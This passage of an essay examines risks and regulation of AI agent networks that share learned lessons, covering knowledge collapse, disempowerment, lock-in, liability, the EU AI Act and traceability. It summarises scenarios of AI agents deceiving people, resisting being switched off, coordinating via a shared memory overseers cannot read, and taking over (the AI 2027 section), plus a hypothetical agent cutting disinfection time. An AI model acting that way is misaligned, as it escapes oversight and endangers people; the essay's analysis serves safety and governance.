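Nobody has measured the real yearly risk, and 0.2% is only an example. The risk is also unlikely to stay constant. If it is *p*₁ in the first year, *p*₂ in the second and so on, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is

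1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The yearly risk might fall as engineers learn from experience. Flying became much safer over the decades, even as the number of flights grew. The risk might instead rise as people come to depend on the network and lose the ability to manage without it. The table starts at 0.2% a year in each case.

| Yearly risk | Chance within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years |
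|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 5% a year | 1.6% | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Stays the same | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| Rises by 5% a year | 2.5% | 9.1% | 34% |

If the yearly risk falls by 5% each year, the total risk never reaches 4%. If it rises by 5% each year, the total after 50 years is more than nine times as high as in the falling case. Yet these cases look much the same for the first decade, when people would be deciding how much to rely on the network.

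A good safety record would do little to distinguish one small yearly risk of catastrophe from another. To show with 95% confidence that a constant yearly risk was below 0.2%, a network would have to run for about 1,500 years without a catastrophe. Operators could learn much more from small accidents and near misses, which happen far more often, if these have the same causes as catastrophes. A long run of good years could also raise the risk by encouraging people to get rid of their backups.

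### Forgetting how to manage without it

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026), Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model a way that good AI advice could leave a society knowing less. According to a summary from MIT, a good decision needs both general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. An investor, for example, needs to know how shares and bonds work and how much risk she can accept.

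When people learn by solving their own problems, they usually add to what everyone knows too. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own software and may post the solution on a public forum. If an AI agent gives her the fix, she saves time but posts nothing on the forum.

General knowledge goes out of date, so people must keep adding to it. If it falls below a critical level, learning becomes less worthwhile, so people learn less and general knowledge falls further. Eventually even the AI's personal advice becomes useless, because nobody has the background to apply it. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off. The model therefore supports a temporary ban on AI agents while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent limit on their accuracy.

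That is a drastic policy to base on a theoretical model. The summary calls the evidence so far suggestive and cites falling activity on Wikipedia and the programming forum Stack Overflow.

Shared learning could make a collapse of human knowledge more or less likely. In the model, collapse is less likely when people pool their knowledge well or when AI adds knowledge of its own, although AI's contribution has to be very strong to stop the erosion completely. A shared-learning network would be extremely good at pooling knowledge among its agents. If the agents wrote their lessons down, people could learn from them too, and human knowledge might grow faster than ever. But if the lessons existed only as weights, the network could keep improving while people's knowledge shrank.

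The loss of a human skill could take decades to show. Suppose 1,000 engineers can run a country's grid by hand, their ages are evenly spread, and each works for 40 years, so 25 retire every year. If no new engineers learn the skill, 750 are left after ten years, which is probably plenty. After 40 years, none are left to teach the next generation.

Losing a skill is much more dangerous when the only alternative is a network whose agents could all fail together. People have given up many other skills without regretting it. Most people can't grow their own food, for example, but they eat better than their ancestors who could, and they can rely on farmers, who won't all forget how to farm at the same time. Preserving a skill may take few resources. According to the MIT summary, AI erodes collective knowledge but doesn't eliminate it in professions with mandatory training, so a country could require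 a few hundred engineers to run the grid by hand for a week every year.

### Losing influence

People could also lose their influence over society without losing their skills, as Kulveit and others argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). According to the summary in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), today's distribution of power depends on economies, states and cultures needing people's work, thought and consent. Workers can strike, customers can buy elsewhere, and voters can remove a government. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, these checks may weaken. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, if each employer or official simply chooses the cheaper option.

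Shared learning would speed this up by making skilled people easier to replace. Suppose the crane operators at one port go on strike. Their employer has to negotiate, because training new operators takes months. But if agents at another port had already learned the job and shared it, the employer could replace the strikers in a day. The first port to automate would weaken the bargaining position of crane operators everywhere.

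Influence doesn't always depend on work. In many democracies, pensioners have considerable political power because they vote and own property, although few of them have jobs. If everyone kept the vote and owned a share of the machines, people might stay in control even if their work were no longer needed. But pensioners rely on working people, including the police officers who enforce their property rights and the officials who count their votes. Nobody knows how well those rights would hold if agents did these jobs too. This is a reason to keep people in such posts even after agents can do the work more cheaply.

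### Networks that are good at spreading

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that competition could gradually favour AI systems with undesirable traits. Natural selection needs variation, inheritance, and differences in how successfully variants reproduce, and Hendrycks thinks AI development has all three. Companies and armies competing with rivals will keep the systems that bring them the most success, which may include ones that deceive people or are hard to switch off.

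Shared learning would make this selection much faster. In the earlier example, a habit with a 5% advantage reached half the agents after 142 daily rounds of sharing, or just under five months. If the habit could spread only through new model releases, at three a year, 142 rounds would take 47 years. Memetic spread could subject values to the same kind of selection.

Selection can also act on whole networks. Suppose two networks start out the same size. One tests every lesson thoroughly and grows by 15% a year, while the other takes more risks and grows by 20%. After 20 years, the careful network has 30% of all agents, and after 50 years it has 11%, even though it never had an accident or made a bad decision.

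Competition doesn't always produce dangerous results, though. Dogs became tamer than their wolf ancestors because people favoured the tame ones. Customers and regulators could likewise favour agents that are honest and easy to correct. This works as long as people do the choosing and can see what they are choosing. In a shared-learning network, agents would make many of the choices about what to copy, faster than people could follow. Rules could still help, since testing would put the careful network at little disadvantage if its rival had to run the same tests.

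### Lock-in

Lock-in happens when a state of affairs becomes very hard to reverse. Human institutions rarely last more than a few centuries, partly because their leaders die and each generation wants something different. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI as capable as people could remove these limits. A computer can store a detailed description of somebody's values and copy it without errors. AI systems could then run institutions that pursued those values for millions of years, if no rival was strong enough to stop them.

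A shared-learning network would be hard to destroy because it can recover from losses, but drift makes it bad at preserving particular values. It is therefore more likely to become permanent with changing values than to lock in one set. People might be unable to do without it even though they couldn't predict what goals it would pursue in 50 years. To keep its values fixed, its owners would have to freeze part of every agent or keep correcting all the agents against a fixed copy.

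Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mainly discuss whether lasting lock-in would be possible, and only an unusually dominant government or company could bring it about. Ordinary lock-in, such as everyone depending on one company's base model, is much more likely but also easier to undo. In 1886, railway companies in the southern United States converted thousands of miles of track to a new gauge in about two days, after months of preparation. They had agreed on the new gauge and still knew how to move the rails. Countries that wanted to replace a worldwide network would also need to agree on a replacement and know how to make the change, and after decades of dependence they might have lost the skills.

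### A story about a collective

The best-known detailed story about a group of AI agents taking over is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. It follows an imaginary company, OpenBrain, whose models come to do most of its research. From early 2027, the company updates the models' weights every day. By autumn, hundreds of thousands of copies of a model called Agent-4 work together like a company inside the company and communicate through a shared memory that people can't read. Agent-4's goals differ from what its developers intended, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

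The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps going because it fears losing to China, and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the other, researchers lock the shared memory so that the copies can no longer coordinate in secret, discover what Agent-4 has been doing, and build a safer replacement.

This is a story of the decisive type, since the takeover takes only a few years. It helps check whether a series of events fits together, and it suggests that the power to cut off shared memory could matter a lot. But it isn't evidence that any of these events will happen, because every step is a writer's choice. Each added detail also makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as written.

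### What 272 experts thought

Saeri and colleagues asked experts to compare 24 kinds of AI risk, including multi-agent risk, which covers the kinds of group failure described earlier, such as collusion and failures that spread from one agent to another. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study ran for three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 of its 272 participants, who came from 37 countries, completed all three. Participants rated the severity only of risks they knew about, and 109 claimed expertise in multi-agent risk.

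For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

The five risks with the highest expected severity were dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risk was not among them, nor among the five that the experts most often named as a top concern. Still, assuming that governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Only five risks remained above 10%, and multi-agent risk was not one of them, so its figure lies between 5% and 10%.

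The ranking may partly reflect how the study classified risks. One expert called multi-agent systems more a catalyst of other risks than a risk of their own, so a cyberattack by a thousand cooperating agents could easily count as a cyberattack risk rather than a multi-agent one. Another feared that people would lose track of millions of agents while depending on them too much to "just turn it off".

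The percentages are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The study also provides little information about the long term, because the researchers decided that asking about the next 10 to 15 years would add much more uncertainty without making the results clearly more useful. At a constant rate, a 5–10% chance in five years becomes a 40–65% chance in 50 years, but nobody in the study made that forecast. A loss of $100 billion would be far less serious than the permanent collapse that Kasirzadeh describes.

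### Why it might not happen

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Electric motors took about 40 years to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Hospitals, banks and power companies adopt new technology especially slowly, because their mistakes can do serious harm and regulators supervise them. On this view, people will discover most problems while the systems are still small, and ordinary institutions such as courts, insurers and safety inspectors will have time to respond.

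This is a strong argument against a sudden catastrophe from a network that nobody has built yet. Shared learning would also need new hardware, common standards and customers willing to accept an agent that changes after testing, all of which would take time. But Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on slow adoption, and software agents can spread faster than electric motors did because they run on computers people already own. An agent that learns a customer's routines by itself also reduces the retraining that slowed the factories.

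Slow adoption gives less protection against accumulative harm. Knowledge collapse and the loss of bargaining power could both happen as slowly as electrification did, and people get used to gradual change more easily. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They write that if AI is a normal technology, problems such as inequality, concentrated power and declining trust matter more than the catastrophes that get most of the attention.

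Sceptics can also point out that the long-range scenarios share many assumptions: developers will build shared-learning networks, these will be cheaper than frozen models with good notes, people will hand over essential work, and nobody will fix the problems as they appear. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because people usually respond to visible harm. They respond much less well to harm they can't see, so the case for worrying depends largely on how visible the early damage would be.

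### What people would lose without such networks

Deciding not to build these networks would also cause harm, which would grow over the decades. In medicine, research findings take about 17 years to reach ordinary practice, according to a widely repeated estimate. Suppose a new treatment would save 1,000 lives a year if every doctor used it, and its use grows steadily from no doctors to all of them over 17 years. In that time, 8,500 more people would die than if every doctor had used it immediately. If a shared-learning network cut the delay to two years, that number would fall to 1,000, so the network would save 7,500 lives for each such treatment.

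The network could also reduce other dangers, for example by spreading warning of an epidemic before the disease does much harm. Without the network, the world would avoid its failures but would respond more slowly to these other dangers.

Most of these gains don't require agents to share lessons within hours. If doctors and engineers spent an extra month testing each lesson before release, a treatment that would have saved 7,500 lives would save about 83 fewer, or roughly 1%. Urgent warnings are an exception, because a month's delay could make them worthless. For most other lessons, a slower network that people could inspect and switch off would keep nearly all the benefit.

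## Who would be responsible, and which rules apply?

Soltoggio and colleagues warn that responsibility may be unclear in a network with no central governance, because each agent can take knowledge from any other, extend it and use it for its own purposes. Many agents may have passed on and extended a piece of knowledge before it does harm.

Suppose an agent made by an American company runs the pumps at a waterworks in Brazil, and an engineer asks it to cut the electricity bill. The agent finds that it can save power by disinfecting the water for less time. The water comes from a clean spring, so nobody falls ill. A hub in Singapore collects the lesson and ranks it highly because of the savings. One night, an agent made by the same company for a German waterworks asks the hub for ways to save electricity and adopts the shortcut. This waterworks takes its water from a river, and 300 people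 fall ill.

| Who | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The American maker | That its agents would learn from others, but not what | Stopped any lesson from changing the disinfection settings |
| The Brazilian waterworks | That costs had fallen and the water was still safe | Labelled the lesson as suitable only for very clean water |
| The hub | That the lesson scored well and was popular | Refused lessons that came without a description of where they work |
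| The German waterworks | That its river water was dirty, but not that its agent had changed | Required a person to approve changes to disinfection |
| The German engineer on duty | That the agent was trying to save power | Noticed the shorter disinfection time on the control screen |

Each of the five has a fairly good excuse, and the lesson was correct where the agent learned it. Each could also have prevented the harm, which makes it tempting to rely on the others. If each independently had a 50% chance of catching the problem, about 3% of such lessons would get past all five. If each left the checking to the others and caught only 10%, about 59% would get through.

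### Who should pay?

People who sue for damages usually have to show that somebody was careless or that a product was defective. The German victims might struggle to show either, because they would need to trace the shortcut through companies in four countries. If their waterworks' agent had blended the shortcut with other lessons, it might no longer exist as a separate lesson.

A simpler rule would make the German waterworks pay even if it had not been careless, and let it try to recover the money from the others. The victims would then have to sue only one organisation, which they could easily find. The waterworks would also have a strong reason to check what its agent learned. But a small waterworks knows much less about the agent than its maker does, and may not have enough money to compensate 300 people.

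Insurance could cover the cost, but shared learning makes the risk harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 waterworks, each with a 1% chance per year of a €1 million claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer pays about €10 million a year and very rarely more than €20 million. If shared lessons cause all the accidents at the same time, the average is still €10 million a year, but the insurer pays €1 billion in one year out of a hundred and nothing in the others. Few insurers could survive that year without help from a government or an industry-wide fund.

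### What the EU's AI Act requires

Some rules already cover AI systems that learn after release. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act gives most duties to the provider, the person or organisation that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. In the example, the American company is the provider and the German waterworks is a deployer.

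The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. These duties are not yet in force. The EU postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety checks, such as lifts and toys.

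Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether learning alone would count as a design change. If it doesn't, a network launched in mid-2027 could change a great deal through learning and remain exempt.

One provision requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect what it learns next. This covers cases like the security agent described earlier, which recorded its own false alarms as attacks. The provision is harder to apply when the loop runs through other companies' agents, because a provider can examine its own system's outputs but may not know that a competitor's agent learned from them and later sent the mistake back.

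The Act also covers changes after release. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment.

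Continual learning would be practically impossible if every lesson required a new assessment, so the Act makes an exception. The European Commission's *Article 43*, in its original wording, exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that the exemption covers systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions.

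This could work quite well for the German waterworks. The American company could declare that its agent may learn to change pump timing by up to 10% but may never shorten disinfection. The shortcut would then fall outside the plan, and the company would have good reason to make the software reject it. A limit like this doesn't require anyone to predict which lesson will arrive or where it will come from.

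### Where a network doesn't fit

The rules are harder to apply when a change exceeds the plan. Under the Act, a deployer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. That makes sense if a company deliberately retrains a system it has bought, but in the waterworks case nobody decided to make the change. The Brazilian agent discovered it, the hub passed it on, and the German agent adopted it overnight. The agents can't be providers, because a provider has to be a person or an organisation.

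*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) shows that responsibility can be unclear even when only one system changes. In its example, a hospital uses four AI systems from different companies. One estimates each patient's surgical risk as a score. Another uses that score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm if the patient gets worse after surgery. The fourth helps allocate beds.

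The first company then updates its system as planned, and its scores become more accurate for elderly patients. But the dosing and alarm systems were built around the old scores, so the alarm system may now work less well even though nobody has changed it. No system has undergone a substantial modification, yet the hospital as a whole may have become less safe. In a shared-learning network, all four systems could be changing every day.

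The first company might never hear about the problem. Schnurr notes that the Act does not appear to require a third party that modifies a system to tell the original provider. A provider that discovers a fault must correct, disable or recall its system and inform the deployers, but it can inform only the customers it knows about. If a competitor's agents have copied the faulty lesson, the provider may not know where it is.

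Providers can also choose how much change to plan for, and a company could describe the expected changes so broadly that almost nothing its agent learned would require a new assessment. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. This would help with gradual drift that weekly checks miss. But he wants routine updates to stay exempt, so that companies don't put off improvements to avoid paperwork. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies that would benefit from this exemption, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although the argument is reasonable in itself.

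General-purpose agents are a bigger problem. An assessor can say what counts as a change to a waterworks agent because it has a definite job. An agent that handles email one day and job applications the next may never have had a conformity assessment to measure changes against. Schnurr points out that such an agent could start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding to use it for that.

Schnurr includes unlearning among the technical changes that can alter a system's risks, so removing a bad lesson might legally require a new assessment. Regulators could avoid delaying urgent removals by letting providers include them in their original plans.

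### Planned changes to medical devices

The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear or approve many devices before companies can sell them, and a significant change can require another application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets the maker of an AI device ask the FDA to agree in advance to a plan for future changes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that if the FDA agrees, the maker doesn't need a new application for each change the plan covers.

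Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* says that a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects. For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many strokes as the old one, with no more false alarms, on scans that the maker had kept out of training. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance creates no legally enforceable duties, so the guidance mainly describes what the agency expects.

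This works well when one maker controls the device and knows roughly how it will change, but less well for a shared-learning network, because a maker can't list what another hospital's device will learn next year. The maker could instead promise to accept any lesson that passes certain tests, but then patients' safety would depend almost entirely on those tests, which may miss rare faults. The maker of the receiving device would also be responsible for training it had not done, on patients whose records it might not be allowed to see.

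A practical compromise would let devices exchange lessons at any time but use them only after the maker has tested them and released a new version. Devices would no longer improve overnight, but hospitals would always know which version they were using and who had approved it.

### Making lessons traceable

Responsibility is much easier to assign if investigators can trace a lesson to its source. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to track agents. Identifiers show which agent took part in an exchange, real-time monitoring is meant to catch problems as they happen, and activity logs provide a record for later. The table shows how each applies to shared lessons.

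| Measure | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Which agent sent the lesson and who owns it | What the lesson does |
| Real-time monitoring | A broken safety limit, or thousands of agents adopting the same lesson within an hour | Slow changes and unfamiliar kinds of harm |
| Activity logs | The route from the first agent to the last, including updates to weights | Anything the agents did not record or the owner has deleted |

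Chan and colleagues suggest attaching a card to an agent's identifier, with information such as test results and past incidents. If the agent learns every night, a card from January may be out of date by June. The identifier would have to name the agent's current version as well as the agent, and the card would have to give the date of the agent's last test.

Logs would be the most useful of the three in the waterworks case, and they needn't be large. A record of the lesson's identifying code, who sent it, who received it and when might take 200 bytes. If a million agents each accepted ten lessons a day, a year of records would take about 730 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The contents of the lessons would take more space, but investigators could ask for those later.

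Deciding how long to keep the logs is harder. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. After six months of daily sharing, the slightly favoured habit described earlier would have reached about 88% of agents, and owners who kept logs only for the minimum time could be deleting the records of how it began. Chan and colleagues recognise that slow harms may require keeping logs after the agents that made them are gone.

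People may not be able to understand even complete records. The investigators of the July 2026 incident relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts from one company's test. Tracing a lesson through hundreds of companies would be harder, even if every company cooperated.

### Privacy and openness

Records of shared lessons can reveal private information even if they contain no names. If a village clinic's agent requests lessons about a rare disease, anyone who sees the request can guess that a patient there has it. Some businesses also pay for AI services that promise not to log their customers' activity. Chan and colleagues suggest that investigators should normally see only summaries, and have to show a strong reason or get an independent party's approval before seeing details about a particular user.

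Agents that people run on their own computers are also hard to track. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power could check large deployments, and that banks and other online services could refuse agents without identifiers. A hub could also refuse unsigned lessons. Two agents could still exchange them directly, but they would lose access to most of the network.

Overly strict requirements could strengthen the large companies that Soltoggio and colleagues hoped to counterbalance. People might have to use an approved company's agent just to book a train or open a bank account. To avoid this, Chan and colleagues point to the model of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites. A similar body could give anyone's agent a free identifier. Chan and colleagues also propose starting with voluntary standards, and perhaps reducing the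 liability of owners who follow them, such as a waterworks that keeps good records.

Chan and colleagues do not call for any of these measures immediately, because they think the measures and their harms need more study. For shared lessons, it is probably best to apply the measures first to agents that could injure many people, such as those running waterworks. Recording every lesson a household agent learns about cooking would greatly reduce privacy for very little gain in safety.

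### Rules across borders

The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI systems there, or if they provide or deploy systems whose output people use there. It would cover the American maker in the example. The Brazilian waterworks is a harder case, because it sells no AI and has no German customers. The Act lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as examples of outputs, and it is unclear whether a lesson that one agent passes to another would count.

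The Act also doesn't cover AI used only for military or national security purposes, and it exempts most free, open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules. A lesson could therefore start in an exempt system and end up in one that the Act covers. German authorities could act against the waterworks, but they might need Singapore's help to stop the hub from distributing the lesson.

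Governments could at least warn one another. In 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. The channel could be valuable if an agent's mistake looked like a deliberate attack by the other country. But it wouldn't by itself give either government any power over a hub in Singapore, or make sure that a waterworks in Germany received the warning.

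Official channels may also be too slow. Under the International Health Regulations, governments have 24 hours to report a possible international health emergency once they have assessed it. In the earlier epidemic example, a bad lesson would reach nearly all of a million agents in that time if there were no repairs. Governments would need to agree in advance on who can pause a hub, for how long, and how its owner can appeal. Diplomats could then deal with less urgent questions, such as who should pay.

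### Is it too early to make rules?

There is a good case for waiting, because networks that share learning between agents barely exist outside laboratories and nobody knows which designs will succeed. Rules written now might address the wrong dangers or protect an inferior design from competition. Soltoggio and colleagues themselves think a single approach to sharing may not be desirable, since different fields have different needs. The EU has had trouble preparing rules even for systems that already exist. Schnurr notes that the European Commission wanted the start date of the high-risk rules to depend on when standards and guidance were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates.

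The main argument against waiting is that technical protocols are hardest to change once everyone uses them. Engineers published a replacement for the Internet's original addressing system in the 1990s because the old one would run out of addresses. Three decades later, a large share of traffic still uses the old system. If millions of agents begin exchanging lessons in a format with no field for recording where each lesson came from, adding one later could be just as slow. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but by the time its problems are clear, changing it is much harder.

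The dilemma is less severe if governments and engineers separate the decisions that are easy to make now from those that are not. A protocol could include optional fields for a lesson's origin, the conditions in which it works and a way to suspend it. These would add a few hundred bytes to each lesson and leave most design choices open. Mistakes in detailed rules on liability and approval would do much more harm, and those rules could wait until there are real networks to study.

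Lawmakers could also pass rules that take effect only when a network reaches a certain size, for example when 100,000 agents with different owners are exchanging lessons that affect public safety. That would exempt small experiments, and lawmakers wouldn't have to guess the date when the rules will be needed. Someone would have to start counting the agents and reporting the total well before a network reached that size.
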